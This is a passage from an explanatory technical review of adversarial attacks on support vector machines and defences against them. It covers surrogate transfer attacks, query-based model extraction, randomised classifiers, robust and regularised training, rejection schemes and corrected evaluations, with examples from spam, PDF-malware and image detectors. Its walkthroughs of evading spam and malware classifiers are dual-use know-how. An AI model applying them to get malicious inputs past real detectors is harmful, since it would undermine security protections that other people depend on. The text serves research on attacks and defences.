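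SVMs with large C were easier to fool than SVMs of the same type with small C. Attacks built on surrogate SVMs with small C transferred better on average, most visibly at a medium budget. Cutting the surrogate's training data to a fifth made little difference. The more closely the surrogate and the target were aligned, as measured by the cosine between them, the closer the surrogate attack came to the damage done with full knowledge. The main findings also held on Android malware.

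An attacker who knows nothing about the target should therefore start with a simple, strongly regularised surrogate. But attacks on such surrogates need larger changes, which are easier to see in an image. For poisoning, the best surrogate is usually regularised about as strongly as the target. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to the poisoning objective, which varies little between training samples for most classifiers, so alignment matters more than smoothness.

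Two years earlier, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow had measured transfer between types of classifier on all ten digits in *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016). A linear SVM misclassified 91.43 per cent of the images they had altered to fool logistic regression, another linear method. Transfer from one SVM to another was weaker than between logistic regression models, where the rate was always above 94 per cent. Papernot and colleagues suggest that the SVM's wide margin might explain this, but weights that vary more between training sets would have the same effect.

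They also showed how an attacker with very little data can build a surrogate from queries:

1. Ask the target to label 100 images, and train a surrogate on the answers.
2. Shift each image slightly in a direction given by the surrogate's gradient, to explore how the target's answers change.
3. Ask the target to label the new images, add them to the training set and retrain.
4. Repeat from step 2.

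Every round doubles the training set, so ten rounds take 102,400 queries. Papernot and colleagues cut this to 3,600 by shifting only a random selection of images in later rounds. When the target was an SVM, this method produced a neural network that agreed with it on 77 per cent of test images and a logistic regression model that agreed on 79 per cent. Without the random selection, the figures were 84 and 82 per cent.

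SVMs did badly as surrogates here. An SVM trained in this way matched another SVM on 79.80 per cent of images, but matched a neural network or logistic regression on only about 12 per cent, close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing among ten digits. This seems to conflict with the results of Demontis and colleagues, whose SVM surrogates worked well against other classifiers. The training data probably explain the difference. Demontis and colleagues used hundreds or thousands of real images, whereas Papernot and colleagues started with 100 and generated the rest with a rule designed for SVMs. Papernot and colleagues suggest trying other rules before drawing a firm conclusion.

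In their best-known test, they uploaded the digits to commercial services that trained classifiers automatically. After 800 queries, a logistic regression surrogate produced images that Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19 per cent of the time and Google's 88.94 per cent. With 6,400 queries, the rate for Amazon rose only to 96.43 per cent. These attacks could change every pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is easily visible. Amazon's classifier turned out to use logistic regression, so the surrogate was the same type of model as its target.

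### Reconstructing the model

A surrogate is an approximation, but the attacker can recover a linear SVM exactly if the system returns scores. With d features there are d weights and one value of b, so d + 1 suitably chosen queries give enough equations to solve for all of them. For the example target, the attacker could query three points:

| Query | Returned score | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
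| (0, 0) | −8 | b = −8 |
| (1, 0) | −5 | w₁ = −5 + 8 = 3 |
| (0, 1) | −4 | w₂ = −4 + 8 = 4 |

For an image with 784 pixels, this takes 785 queries.

If the system returns only labels, the attacker can search for the boundary. The label changes at some point on the line between a malicious input and a legitimate one. Testing the midpoint shows which half contains that point, and 20 tests narrow its position to about a millionth of the original distance. In general, d boundary points determine the hyperplane in d dimensions, so an image with 784 pixels requires about 15,700 queries. The labels reveal the weights only up to a common scale, but that is enough for an evasion attack. Withholding scores therefore multiplies the number of queries by about 20 but doesn't prevent the attack. Real features can make the attack harder, since the attacker may not be able to create an email or file that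 matches every midpoint.

An attacker can evade a classifier without learning its whole boundary. Lowd and Meek showed that an attacker can use queries to efficiently find a small change that gets an input past a linear classifier. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* extends this result to any classifier where one of the two classes fills a convex region (one without dents or holes). The number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features, and the attacker never reconstructs the boundary. Linear SVMs meet the convexity condition, but SVMs with curved boundaries generally don't.

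A broader result also covers curved boundaries. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, prove that if a defender can efficiently learn a type of classifier, an attacker can efficiently copy it to any desired accuracy. The result requires the defender's learning method to find a good classifier of that type for any source of data. The attacker applies the same method to inputs that the target has labelled. The target itself fits those labels perfectly, so the method will find a classifier close to it.

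Vorobeychik and Li tested this on spam filters trained on a public collection of Enron company emails. The attacker's copy of an SVM was more accurate than its copy of a naive Bayes filter, and they attribute this largely to the SVM being the better learning algorithm. However, the proof guarantees that the copy agrees with the original filter only on inputs like those the attacker has observed. An evasion attack may change an input until it is very different from those, and a copy that is accurate overall can still be wrong on such inputs.

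### Answering with a random classifier

All these methods assume that the target gives consistent answers. In *Adding Robustness to Support Vector Machines Against Adversarial Reverse Engineering*, Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang (2014) propose removing that consistency by drawing a classifier at random for each query.

To see what this does, suppose the defender of the example SVM draws each weight from a normal distribution centred on its usual value, 3 or 4, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and keeps b at −8. The score of an input x then varies around its usual value with a standard deviation of 0.5·‖x‖. An attacker who moves the input (3, 1) in the best direction for the average SVM faces these odds:

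| Distance moved | New point | Average score | Chance that the SVM flags it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 1) | 5 | 99.9% |
| 1 | (2.4, 0.2) | 0 | 50% |
| 1.2 | (2.28, 0.04) | −1 | 19% |
| 1.5 | (2.1, −0.2) | −2.5 | 0.9% |

An attacker could evade the fixed SVM by moving any distance above 1, but now has to move further to be reasonably sure of success. This defence reduces accuracy, because a legitimate input at (2.28, 0.04) also has a 19 per cent chance of causing a false alarm.

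An attacker can weaken the defence by averaging the answers to repeated queries. By sending the same input 100 times, the attacker can estimate its chance of detection to within about 10 percentage points. The majority answer is also the average SVM's answer, so the attacker can still search for that SVM's boundary, though this takes many more queries. Limiting repeated queries would make this attack harder.

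Vorobeychik and Li show that some error remains even with unlimited observations, if the attacker has to settle on a single classifier as a copy. Suppose the defender uses one classifier with probability p and another with probability 1 − p, and the two disagree on a share Δ of inputs. The best copy then differs from the target's answers at a rate of

Δ · min(p, 1 − p)

If the classifiers disagree on 8 per cent of inputs and the defender uses them equally often, the copy is wrong 4 per cent of the time. This limits how well the copy predicts individual answers, but it gives less protection against evasion than it might seem to, because an attacker who finds a disguise that both classifiers accept doesn't need to know which one the defender will draw.

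The formula also shows how to choose p. If the classifiers have error rates of 6 and 4 per cent, using them equally gives the defender an average error of 5 per cent, one point more than using the better classifier alone. Both this added error and the attacker's error grow in proportion to how often the defender uses the worse classifier, up to half the time. The best choice is therefore either equal use, if confusing the attacker is worth the lost accuracy, or the better classifier alone. When Vorobeychik and Li model the attacks themselves, equal use is best against highly targeted attacks, and the better classifier alone is usually best against indiscriminate ones.

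One defence, tested on the Enron emails, uses two SVMs trained on separate halves of the features and chooses between them at random. This made the SVMs harder to copy when the defender had little training data. With more data, the two SVMs became more accurate and therefore more alike, and most of the benefit disappeared. Random answers also don't make a surrogate trained on true labels, like those of Demontis and colleagues, any less accurate, because that attacker never queries the target.

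## Do regularisation and input noise make an SVM harder to evade?

Regularisation can make a linear SVM harder to evade, but only if the penalty on the weights suits the changes the attacker can make. Training on worst-case inputs produces the same kind of penalty and usually lowers accuracy somewhat when there is no attack. Random noise helps much less. Taking a majority vote over noisy copies of an input doesn't change a linear SVM's decision.

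### The worst-case hinge loss

Suppose an attacker can change an input x by any r of size at most ε. By Hölder's inequality, this lowers y·g(x) by at most ε‖w‖ₛ, where ‖w‖ₛ is again the dual norm of the weights, and some change achieves the full amount. The largest hinge loss the attacker can cause is therefore

max(0, 1 − y·g(x) + ε‖w‖ₛ)

In the six-email example, the weights (0.5, −0.5) have a Euclidean length of 0.71. Email 2 has a score of 1 and no hinge loss. If a spammer can move it a distance of 1, its worst-case score is 0.29 and its worst-case loss is 0.71. Email 1 has a score of 2, so it still has no loss after the same attack.

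A designer can train the SVM on this worst-case loss instead of the ordinary one. Every training point where the worst-case loss is positive adds ε‖w‖ₛ to the total, so training discourages large weights even without a separate penalty.

Shrinking the weights doesn't by itself make an SVM harder to evade. Halving w and b halves both the numerator and the denominator of the distance formula |g(x)|/‖w‖ₛ, so the distance to the boundary stays the same. Lowering C from 1 to 0.3 in the example leaves the boundary where it was, and email 2 is still 1.41 away from it. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a classifier still gets right under attack, is also the same for both values of C. The filter classifies four of the six emails correctly if an attacker can move each by 1, and two if the attacker can move each by 1.5.

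Regularisation therefore makes evasion harder only if it changes the boundary's direction or position. This fits the earlier PDF experiment, where changing C did not protect linear SVMs from Biggio and colleagues' attack.

### When regularisation equals robust training

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that regularised training already defends against one kind of attacker. This attacker moves the training points and has a total budget c to share among them. If no hyperplane separates the training data without error, minimising the worst-case total hinge loss is the same problem as

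minimise c‖w‖ + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ·g(xᵢ))

where ‖w‖ is the dual of the norm that measures the attacker's changes.

The proof relies on the fact that every boundary the defender could pick misclassifies at least one training point. That point already has a positive loss, so the attacker can use the whole budget c on it and increase the total loss by exactly c‖w‖. Spreading the budget over several points can't increase the loss further, because one unit of change never adds more than ‖w‖.

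The standard SVM penalises ½‖w‖² instead of ‖w‖, but the two problems have the same solution when c = ‖w‖/C. Training the six-email filter with C = 1 therefore gives the best defence against a total budget of 0.71, and training it with C = 0.3 gives the best defence against a total budget of 1.41.

A real spammer is stronger than this attacker because each message has its own budget. A budget of 0.71 shared among six emails is only about 0.12 each. Xu and colleagues considered giving each of m training points its own budget c, but rejected this as too cautious because it allows a total change of mc. That objection is reasonable for noise, which seldom pushes every point in its worst direction at once, but an evasion attack does push every malicious input that way.

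The theorem also treats both classes alike, although an attacker is likely to alter only malicious inputs. Demontis notes that a designer can allow for this by using a different C for each class, but reports that doing so improved security only slightly.

If a hyperplane separates the data, the attacker has to use some of the budget before causing any loss, so the damage is less than c‖w‖. This condition always holds for a Gaussian kernel, because its feature map makes any set of distinct points separable.

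Kernels bring a more serious limit. The theorem then covers changes to the mapped points in the kernel's richer space, whereas a real attacker changes the raw input. Yadav and colleagues make this criticism and add that Xu and colleagues tested nothing experimentally. Xu and colleagues do connect the two spaces. With a Gaussian kernel, changing the input by r moves the mapped point a distance of

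√(2 − 2·exp(−γ‖r‖²))

With γ = 0.5, an input change of 1 becomes a mapped change of 0.89, so an SVM protected against all mapped changes up to 0.89 is also protected against input changes up to 1. But the mapped distance never exceeds 1.41, however far the input moves, and most changes in the mapped space don't correspond to any real input. A limit on the mapped change is therefore a poor guide to how much an attacker has to alter a file or an image.

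For curved boundaries in general, training on worst-case inputs amounts to adding a different penalty. *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (2026) builds on a result for binary classifiers with boundaries of any shape, in which the penalty is a form of the boundary's length.

### The penalty should match the attack

The dual norm determines which weights make an SVM hardest to evade. Suppose two linear SVMs with four features both give a malicious input a score of 2. One has even weights, (1, 1, 1, 1), and the other has sparse (mostly zero) weights, (2, 0, 0, 0).

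| How the attacker's change is measured | Smallest change, even weights | Smallest change, sparse weights |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any feature | 2/4 = 0.5 | 2/2 = 1 |
| Euclidean distance | 2/2 = 1 | 2/2 = 1 |
| Total change | 2/1 = 2 | 2/2 = 1 |

An attacker who can slightly alter every feature gains from every nonzero weight, so sparse weights are safer. An L1 penalty produces sparse weights by penalising the sum of their absolute values, which pushes many of them to zero. An attacker who makes large changes to a few features targets those with the largest weights. An L-infinity penalty counters this by penalising only the largest absolute weight, which evens the weights out. The standard SVM penalty suits defence against an attacker whose changes are limited by Euclidean distance.

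The differences grow with the number of features. With 100 features and weight vectors of equal Euclidean length, the better choice of weights can make the smallest change an attacker needs ten times as large. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, a statement about robustness is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the norm.

*Difference of Convex programming in adversarial SVM* (Astorino, Gaudioso and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that recommends an L1 penalty against attacks that change only a few features. The calculation above contradicts this advice for an attacker who can change any feature. An L1 penalty might still help if the attacker can't alter the few features it keeps.

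Sparsity can also be applied to the inputs. In *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018) convert each input to a sparse form before passing it to a linear classifier. Their analysis and their tests on handwritten digits showed that this reduces the effect of small changes to every feature.

### Even weights against spam and malicious PDFs

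Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, compared five penalties on real detection tasks. Besides the three above, they tested the elastic net, which mixes the L1 and standard penalties, and a new "octagonal" penalty:

(1 − ρ)·(sum of absolute weights) + ρ·(largest absolute weight)

A small ρ gives sparser weights and a large ρ gives more even ones. Sparse weights are useful on phones and other small devices because they save memory and computing time.

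The spam filter checked whether each of 200 words was present, and the attacker could add or remove any of them. The PDF detector counted 114 keywords, which the attacker could only add. For each task, Demontis and colleagues drew 500 legitimate and 500 malicious samples, used half for training and half for testing, and repeated this five times. They measured evenness as the average absolute weight divided by the largest, so 100 per cent means all weights are equal in magnitude.

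| Penalty | PDF: weights equal to zero | PDF: evenness | Spam: weights equal to zero | Spam: evenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% | 47% | 0% | 37% |
| L-infinity | 0% | 100% | 4% | 96% |
| L1 | 91% | 2% | 86% | 4% |
| Elastic net | 55% | 13% | 67% | 6% |
| Octagonal | 69% | 29% | 12% | 88% |

The SVM with the L-infinity penalty was the most secure on both tasks, as its performance fell most slowly when the attacker changed more words or keywords. The SVM with the octagonal penalty came reasonably close. More than two thirds of its weights were zero on the PDF data, but only 12 per cent were zero on the spam data, where Demontis and colleagues had chosen settings that favoured even weights.

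On the PDF data, the octagonal SVM was also more secure than the standard one, even though its weights were less even. The attacker could only add keywords, so large positive weights did not help the attacker evade detection, although they lowered the evenness score. A designer who knows whether an attacker can increase or decrease each feature should therefore limit the weights that the attacker can exploit. Sec-SVM, a later method for detecting Android malware, does this by setting a separate limit on each weight.

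Demontis and colleagues also altered an image of a 9 so that SVMs would take it for an 8. When they limited the total change, only the L-infinity and octagonal SVMs still recognised the 9. When they limited the Euclidean distance, only the standard and elastic-net SVMs did. The theory predicts these results for the L-infinity and standard penalties, but they come from a single image. None of the experiments used small, equal limits on every feature, the case in which an L1 penalty should do best.

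### Training against a modelled attacker

A norm only crudely describes what an attacker can do. In *Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning*, Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2012) instead trained linear SVMs against two explicit models of an attacker who moves only malicious examples.

In the "free-range" model, each feature can move by up to a fixed fraction of the way to its lowest or highest possible value. In the "restrained" model, a feature with value x can only move towards a target t, such as its average among legitimate examples, by at most

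A · (1 − B·|t − x| / (|x| + |t|)) · |t − x|

A and B lie between 0 and 1. Increasing A lets features move further, and increasing B reduces the movement allowed, most strongly for features far from the target. For example, with A = 1 and B = 0.5, a feature at 3 with a target of 1 can move by up to 1.5.

For fixed weights, finding the attacker's most damaging move is a linear problem. Zhou and colleagues replace it with its dual, which makes training a single convex problem that a standard solver can handle.

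They tested the SVMs on 4,601 emails and 350,000 web pages, using small samples for training. The test attack matched neither model. It moved each malicious example some fraction of the way towards a randomly chosen legitimate one. These are the accuracies when the free-range model allowed half the possible movement and the restrained model used middle settings:

| Data and classifier | No attack | Moved 30% | Moved 50% | Moved 70% |
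|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email, standard SVM | 88.1% | 80.9% | 74.2% | 68.0% |
| Email, free-range | 87.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% | 80.4% |
| Email, restrained | 87.4% | 86.0% | 84.9% | 80.4% |
| Web, standard SVM | 87.4% | 76.9% | 64.4% | 53.4% |
| Web, free-range | 68.4% | 64.9% | 61.7% | 65.8% |
| Web, restrained | 85.5% | 83.3% | 77.2% | 64.1% |

The restrained results come from separate runs, in which the standard SVM's accuracy differed by up to about two points.

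On email, the defence reduced accuracy by about one point without an attack and raised it by about 12 points under the 70 per cent attack. On web pages, where the classes overlap more, the free-range SVM lost 19 points even without an attack. With a still more pessimistic setting, its accuracy was 60.6 per cent at every attack strength, which suggests that it put every page in the same class. Without an attack, restrained training kept its full accuracy on web pages only at the mildest settings, although Zhou and colleagues write that it loses no accuracy in that case. The most cautious setting reduced accuracy from 87.1 to 82.2 per cent.

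None of these SVMs could detect malicious examples whose features an attacker had changed to match those of legitimate ones exactly. No classifier can distinguish a spam email from a legitimate one using features that are identical in both.

Zhou and colleagues also describe an earlier SVM by Globerson and Roweis that minimises the hinge loss when an attacker can delete up to K features. This stops the SVM from relying too much on any one feature, much as an L-infinity penalty does. A related paper, *Sparse Bayesian Adversarial Learning Using Relevance Vector Machine Ensembles* (Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Thuraisingham, 2012), uses relevance vector machines, which are sparse probabilistic relatives of the SVM, and varies their kernel parameters during training to represent possible attacks.

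### Adversarial training and the robust SVM

Neural networks have no convex training problem of this kind, so their designers usually generate attacks during training and adjust the weights step by step. This is called adversarial training. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, analysed what it does to a linear classifier when the attacker can change every feature by up to c. They used the logistic loss, a smooth relative of the hinge loss:

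ln(1 + exp(−y·(w·x) + c‖w‖₁))

The dual norm appears inside the loss, as in the worst-case hinge loss. Xu and colleagues' theorem applies only to data that no hyperplane can separate. Feng and Paudice instead assume that a hyperplane can still separate the data after the worst permitted changes. Under this assumption, they prove that gradient descent with any constant step size approaches the direction of a robust SVM. This SVM has the widest margin on a dataset in which each training point becomes a cube of all its permitted changes.

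One of their examples shows how this produces sparse weights. The training points are (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), both in the positive class, with b fixed at 0 and c at 0.25. An ordinary SVM gives weights in the direction (0.89, 0.45), but the attacker can reduce the first point's second feature to zero, so relying on that feature brings no guaranteed benefit. The robust SVM gives that feature zero weight and uses the direction (1, 0), which raises the worst-case margin from 0.22 to 0.25.

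With gradient descent, the error in direction shrinks roughly like ln(ln t)/ln t after t steps, so it is still about 0.19 after a million steps. Feng and Paudice prove that, for any number of steps, some dataset keeps the loss above a fixed level whatever the step size. For a linear SVM, solving the convex problem directly makes more sense.

Another common approach is to attack a trained classifier, add the altered inputs to the training data and retrain. Meyers (2024) found that this was unlikely to stop an attacker even on linearly separable data. Retraining this way greatly increased computing time and didn't reliably prevent high-confidence mistakes. Meyers also found that more robust models tended to be less accurate on unaltered inputs.

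### Training on noisy copies

A simpler method is to add random noise to the training examples. If every feature receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, a linear SVM's score varies with standard deviation σ‖w‖₂. This raises the average hinge loss from zero to about 0.4σ‖w‖₂ for a point exactly on the edge of the margin, but barely changes it for points far from the edge on either side. Noise therefore acts as a mild version of the standard SVM penalty that mostly affects points near the edge.

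Random input noise is a weak substitute for an attack because most of it points in directions that hardly affect the SVM's score. In an image with 784 pixels, noise with standard deviation σ in each pixel has a typical length of 28σ, because 28 is the square root of 784. An attacker who makes a change of the same length in the worst direction moves the score 28 times as far as the noise typically does.

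Noise is a more useful guide to regularisation when the threat is random error. Xu and colleagues suggest setting c so that the total noise exceeds it only rarely, say 5 per cent of the time. The regularised objective is then an upper bound on the noisy training loss with 95 per cent probability.

### Voting over noisy inputs

Randomised smoothing adds noise when the classifier is in use. The system makes many noisy copies of an input, classifies each one and returns the majority answer. For a linear SVM, the share of copies that it flags as malicious is

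p = Φ(g(x) / (σ‖w‖₂))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This share is above one half exactly when g(x) is positive, so the majority answer is always the SVM's ordinary answer.

Smoothing also provides a certificate, a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the prediction. For an input in the malicious class, the certified Euclidean radius is σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Substituting the value of p gives

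σ · g(x) / (σ‖w‖₂) = g(x) / ‖w‖₂

which is the ordinary distance to the boundary. Take the earlier SVM with w = (3, 4) and the input (3, 1), which is a distance of 1 from the boundary:

| Noise σ | Copies flagged as malicious | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97.7% | 0.5 × 2 = 1 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| 2 | 69.1% | 2 × 0.5 = 1 |

In practice the result is worse, because the system has to estimate p from a limited number of copies. Even if 1,000 copies all receive the same answer, this shows with 99.9 per cent confidence only that p is above 99.3 per cent, which limits the certified radius to about 2.46σ. With σ = 0.1, smoothing would certify a radius of at most 0.25 for the example input after a thousand classifications, while the distance formula gives a radius of 1 after one.

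Adding noise once, without a vote, changes decisions but makes the SVM less accurate. With σ = 0.5, the example SVM would miss the unaltered malicious input 2.3 per cent of the time and flag a legitimate input at a distance of 0.5 from the boundary 16 per cent of the time. Noise that protects the privacy of training records is a separate technique.

Smoothing can change the predicted class when the boundary is curved. Averaging a Gaussian-kernel SVM's score over Gaussian input noise with standard deviation σ widens the kernel by replacing γ with γ/(1 + 2γσ²). It also multiplies every kernel term by (1 + 2γσ²)^(−d/2), where d is the number of features. With γ = 0.5 and σ = 1, γ falls to 0.25. The multiplier is 0.71 for one feature but practically zero for 784, so the bias b determines the class of every input. The noise therefore has to be small compared with the width of the kernel, especially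 when there are many features.

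## Does it help to limit the region an SVM accepts as legitimate?

Shrinking the legitimate region stops attackers from evading an SVM with inputs that resemble nothing in its training data. They have to imitate real legitimate examples, which takes more changes and is sometimes impossible. It also causes more false alarms. Flawed tests have overstated the protection. One design's robust accuracy fell from 75 per cent to 3 per cent after researchers corrected the attack used to test it.

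### Blind spots

A linear boundary divides all of space in two, including regions with no training data, which are called blind spots. The six-email filter was trained on messages with at most five office words. A spam message with five sales words and 1,000 office words scores 0.5·5 − 0.5·1,000 = −497.5, so the filter accepts it far more confidently than any legitimate email in its training set, where the lowest score was −2.

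Blind spots arise because training counts only errors on the training data. Classifying a region with no examples as legitimate therefore adds no more error than classifying it as malicious. Biggio and Corona argued in *One-and-a-half-class multiple classifier systems for secure learning against evasion attacks* (2015) that designers should treat such regions as malicious. Legitimate inputs seldom fall there, so doing this should cause few extra false alarms.

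With a Gaussian kernel, the sign of b decides whether the SVM accepts its blind spots. Take the earlier one-feature SVM with γ = 0.5, a malicious support vector at 0 and a legitimate one at 2, both with α = 1:

| Input | Score with b = −0.2 | Score with b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | −0.20 (accepted) | 0.20 (flagged) |
| 0 | 0.66 (flagged) | 1.06 (flagged) |
| 2 | −1.06 (accepted) | −0.66 (accepted) |
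| 6 | −0.20 (accepted) | 0.20 (flagged) |

With b = −0.2, the SVM flags only inputs between −1.79 and 0.83 and accepts everything else. With b = 0.2, it accepts only inputs between 1.17 and 3.79. An attacker who starts at 0 then has to move right by 1.17 instead of 0.83, and can no longer evade detection by moving left. But a legitimate input at 1, previously accepted, now raises a false alarm. Training doesn't guarantee a positive b, so the designer may have to increase it afterwards.

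### One-and-a-half-class systems

A one-class SVM trained on legitimate examples can enclose them, but it ignores what the designer knows about malicious ones. Biggio and Corona therefore combine both types of SVM:

1. A two-class SVM scores the input as usual.
2. Two one-class SVMs, one trained on legitimate examples and the other on malicious ones, add a score each.
3. A final one-class SVM, which has learned what these three scores look like for legitimate examples, makes the decision.

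Under this rule, an unusually low two-class score is itself suspicious. The padded spam message scores −497.5, far below a legitimate email's score, so the final SVM can flag it.

Biggio and Corona tested the system on 5,000 emails and 2,000 PDF files. The emails were described by 500 words that the attacker could add or remove, while in the PDF files the attacker could only add keywords. They measured the average detection rate at false-alarm rates of up to 1 per cent. One attacker knew the whole system and followed the gradient of its combined score. Another attacked a surrogate trained on a fifth as much data.

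Without an attack, the combined system detected about as much spam as the two-class SVM, while the one-class SVMs detected very little. As the attacker changed more words, the two-class SVM's detection rate fell sharply, but the combined system's fell more slowly. On PDF files, the combined system did slightly worse than the two-class SVM when there was no attack and much better when there was one.

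The PDF attacker's inability to remove content helps to explain this. Malware that keeps its telltale keywords stays unlike a legitimate file, however much harmless content its author adds. A designer can also use this restriction by forbidding negative weights, so that added content never lowers the score.

In a doctoral thesis, Russu replaced the two-class SVM with a random forest to detect malicious code in PDF and Flash files. The attack copied function calls from legitimate files into malware. This sharply reduced the forest's detection rate, while the combined system remained much more secure. However, the attacker only imitated legitimate files and didn't optimise against the combined rule, so this is weaker evidence than the earlier test. *Improving the security of image manipulation detection* (Barni, Nowroozi and Tondi, 2020) applied the architecture to detecting manipulated images,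 aiming to resist attackers with full knowledge.

### Enclosing the class with a single SVM

In *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks*, Russu, Demontis and colleagues (2016) adjust a single SVM to shape the region it accepts as legitimate. They recommend a Gaussian kernel when an attacker makes small changes to many features. When an attacker makes large changes to a few features, they recommend a Laplacian kernel, which uses the sum of the absolute differences between features instead of the squared distance. They also suggest using a lower C or a smaller γ for malicious examples. A lower C lowers the cap on these examples' multipliers, so the score falls less as an input moves away from them, while a smaller γ extends their influence further.

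Russu supports this advice with a bound on how far the score can fall when an input moves from x to x′. For the Gaussian kernel it is

g(x) − g(x′) ≤ (g(x) − b) · (1 − exp(−γ‖x′ − x‖²))

The bound doesn't hold in general, because it leaves out the increasing influence of legitimate support vectors as the input approaches them. In the one-feature example, moving from 0 to 2 lowers the score by 1.73, but the formula allows a drop of at most 0.75. The advice therefore has to rest on experiments.

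Russu trained Laplacian SVMs on 5,000 PDF files containing JavaScript and tested them on another 5,000, against an attacker who could add up to 100 function calls. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, using a different C for each class gave the best security. Using a different γ for each class helped less but beat the plain SVM. Separate values of C had made little difference for linear SVMs.

Two of Russu's choices favoured the defence: picking the SVMs' settings by simulating the attack in advance, and keeping only features that are more common in malware, which makes legitimate files harder to imitate.

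### Open-set SVMs

Open-set recognition deals with the related problem of inputs from classes that were missing during training. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) describes one definition of "open space", the region further than a distance r from every training example. The aim is to include as little open space as possible in the accepted region.

One early design, the 1-vs-Set machine, adds a second boundary parallel to the first and accepts only the slab between them. If the six-email filter accepted only scores between −3 and 0, it would catch the padded spam message. But the slab is still infinitely long, so an email with 501 sales words and 503 office words, which scores −1, gets through.

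*Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) describes the two tests that the Weibull-calibrated SVM, or W-SVM, applies to an input. The W-SVM first rejects the input if a one-class SVM gives it a probability below 0.001 of belonging to the class. Otherwise, it converts a two-class SVM's score into two more probabilities, one based on the class's own examples and one based on the other classes, and accepts the input if their product is high enough. The recommended threshold is half the problem's "openness", a measure of how many unseen classes to expect, which the designer of a malware detector can hardly know in advance.

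Calibrated probabilities alone don't guarantee a limited region. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021) notes that the W-SVM relies on its one-class model to limit the region, and that the related PI-SVM doesn't always limit it. The survey also mentions a W-SVM system for detecting network intrusions. *An In-Depth Study on Open-Set Camera Model Identification* (2019) considers several open-set SVMs for recognising which camera model took a photograph. Unknown camera models don't adapt to the classifier as an attacker can, so success on such tasks is weak evidence of resistance to attack.

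### Rejecting unfamiliar images

Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017), in *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?*, used rejection to protect the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot. A neural network turns each image into 4,096 features, and one SVM per object scores them. A positive score means that the object is present. The usual rule picks the object with the highest score. Melis and colleagues accept that choice only if the score is above zero, and otherwise the robot can ask a person. This threshold rejects inputs far from the training data only if every SVM's bias term, b, is negative.

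They tested Gaussian SVMs on 28 objects and on a subset of seven. In most cases, rejection made accuracy fall much more slowly as the attack budget grew. Accuracy rose at first, because slightly altered images landed in empty regions and the system rejected them. With larger budgets, the images reached regions full of another object's examples, where rejection no longer helped. A stricter threshold, which made each SVM miss 5 per cent more of its own object's images, improved security further.

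In *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples*, Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues (2019) extended the idea to three layers of a network. A Gaussian SVM scores the features at each layer, another combines the results, and the system rejects the image if no class scores above a threshold. They set the threshold to reject 10 per cent of unaltered images. On handwritten digits and small colour photographs, this design did slightly better under attack than rejection based on the last layer alone, and both did better than an undefended network.

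When testing the system under attack, Sotgiu and colleagues count every rejection as a correct answer. A system that rejected everything would therefore have perfect robust accuracy, so the figure means little unless it is read alongside the system's 10 per cent rejection rate on ordinary images.

### Attacking the rejection rule

An attacker who ignores the rejection rule may steer an image straight into the rejected region. To avoid this, Sotgiu and colleagues had their attacker minimise

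(score of the true class) − (highest score of any other class)

leaving the rejection option out of the comparison. Melis and colleagues had used the same objective.

This objective can still mislead the search. Suppose the threshold is zero. An image that scores −0.9 for the true class and −0.2 for the best alternative has a difference of −0.7, but the system rejects it because both scores are below the threshold. An image that scores 0.1 and 0.5 fools the system, but its difference is only −0.4, so the search ranks it below the rejected image.

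In *FADER*, Crecchi, Melis and colleagues (2020) found that attacks on deep neural rejection often stalled inside the rejected region, where the gradient is close to zero. To get around this, they computed the gradient on a copy of the system with a smaller γ, which has a smoother surface.

In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) then showed how much such problems had inflated the results. They first repeated the original style of attack on 100 test images, which left deep neural rejection with a robust accuracy of 75 per cent. Every one of these attacks stopped while it was still improving. An attack with no limit on how much it could change the image also failed on all ten images they checked. This is a clear sign of a faulty search, since an unlimited attacker could submit a picture of something else.

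Running the attack for more steps, with an objective that kept the search from getting trapped in the rejected region, cut robust accuracy to 3 per cent. The automatic attack AutoPGD cut it to 2 per cent with one objective but only to 20 per cent with another, which failed because the Gaussian SVM gives nearly equal scores far from its training data. Four of the researchers who had proposed deep neural rejection took part in this work.

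The result also casts doubt on the one-and-a-half-class system. Biggio and Corona attacked the complete system and started the search from several points to avoid poor solutions. But their system also feeds the scores of Gaussian SVMs into another Gaussian SVM, so the same flat regions could have stopped the attack early. It would make sense to add the mimicry term in a new test.

Evasion is harder for attackers who work from a surrogate model. In Crecchi and colleagues' tests on digits, the largest changes sometimes moved images past the other class and into regions without training data, where several of the detectors rejected them again.

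### False alarms, drift and distance

Rejecting 10 per cent of ordinary inputs may be acceptable for a robot that can ask for help. At that rate, a mail provider handling 10,000 legitimate messages a day would block 1,000 of them, compared with 100 at the 1 per cent rate used in the spam tests. Lowering the threshold blocks fewer legitimate messages but lets more attacks through.

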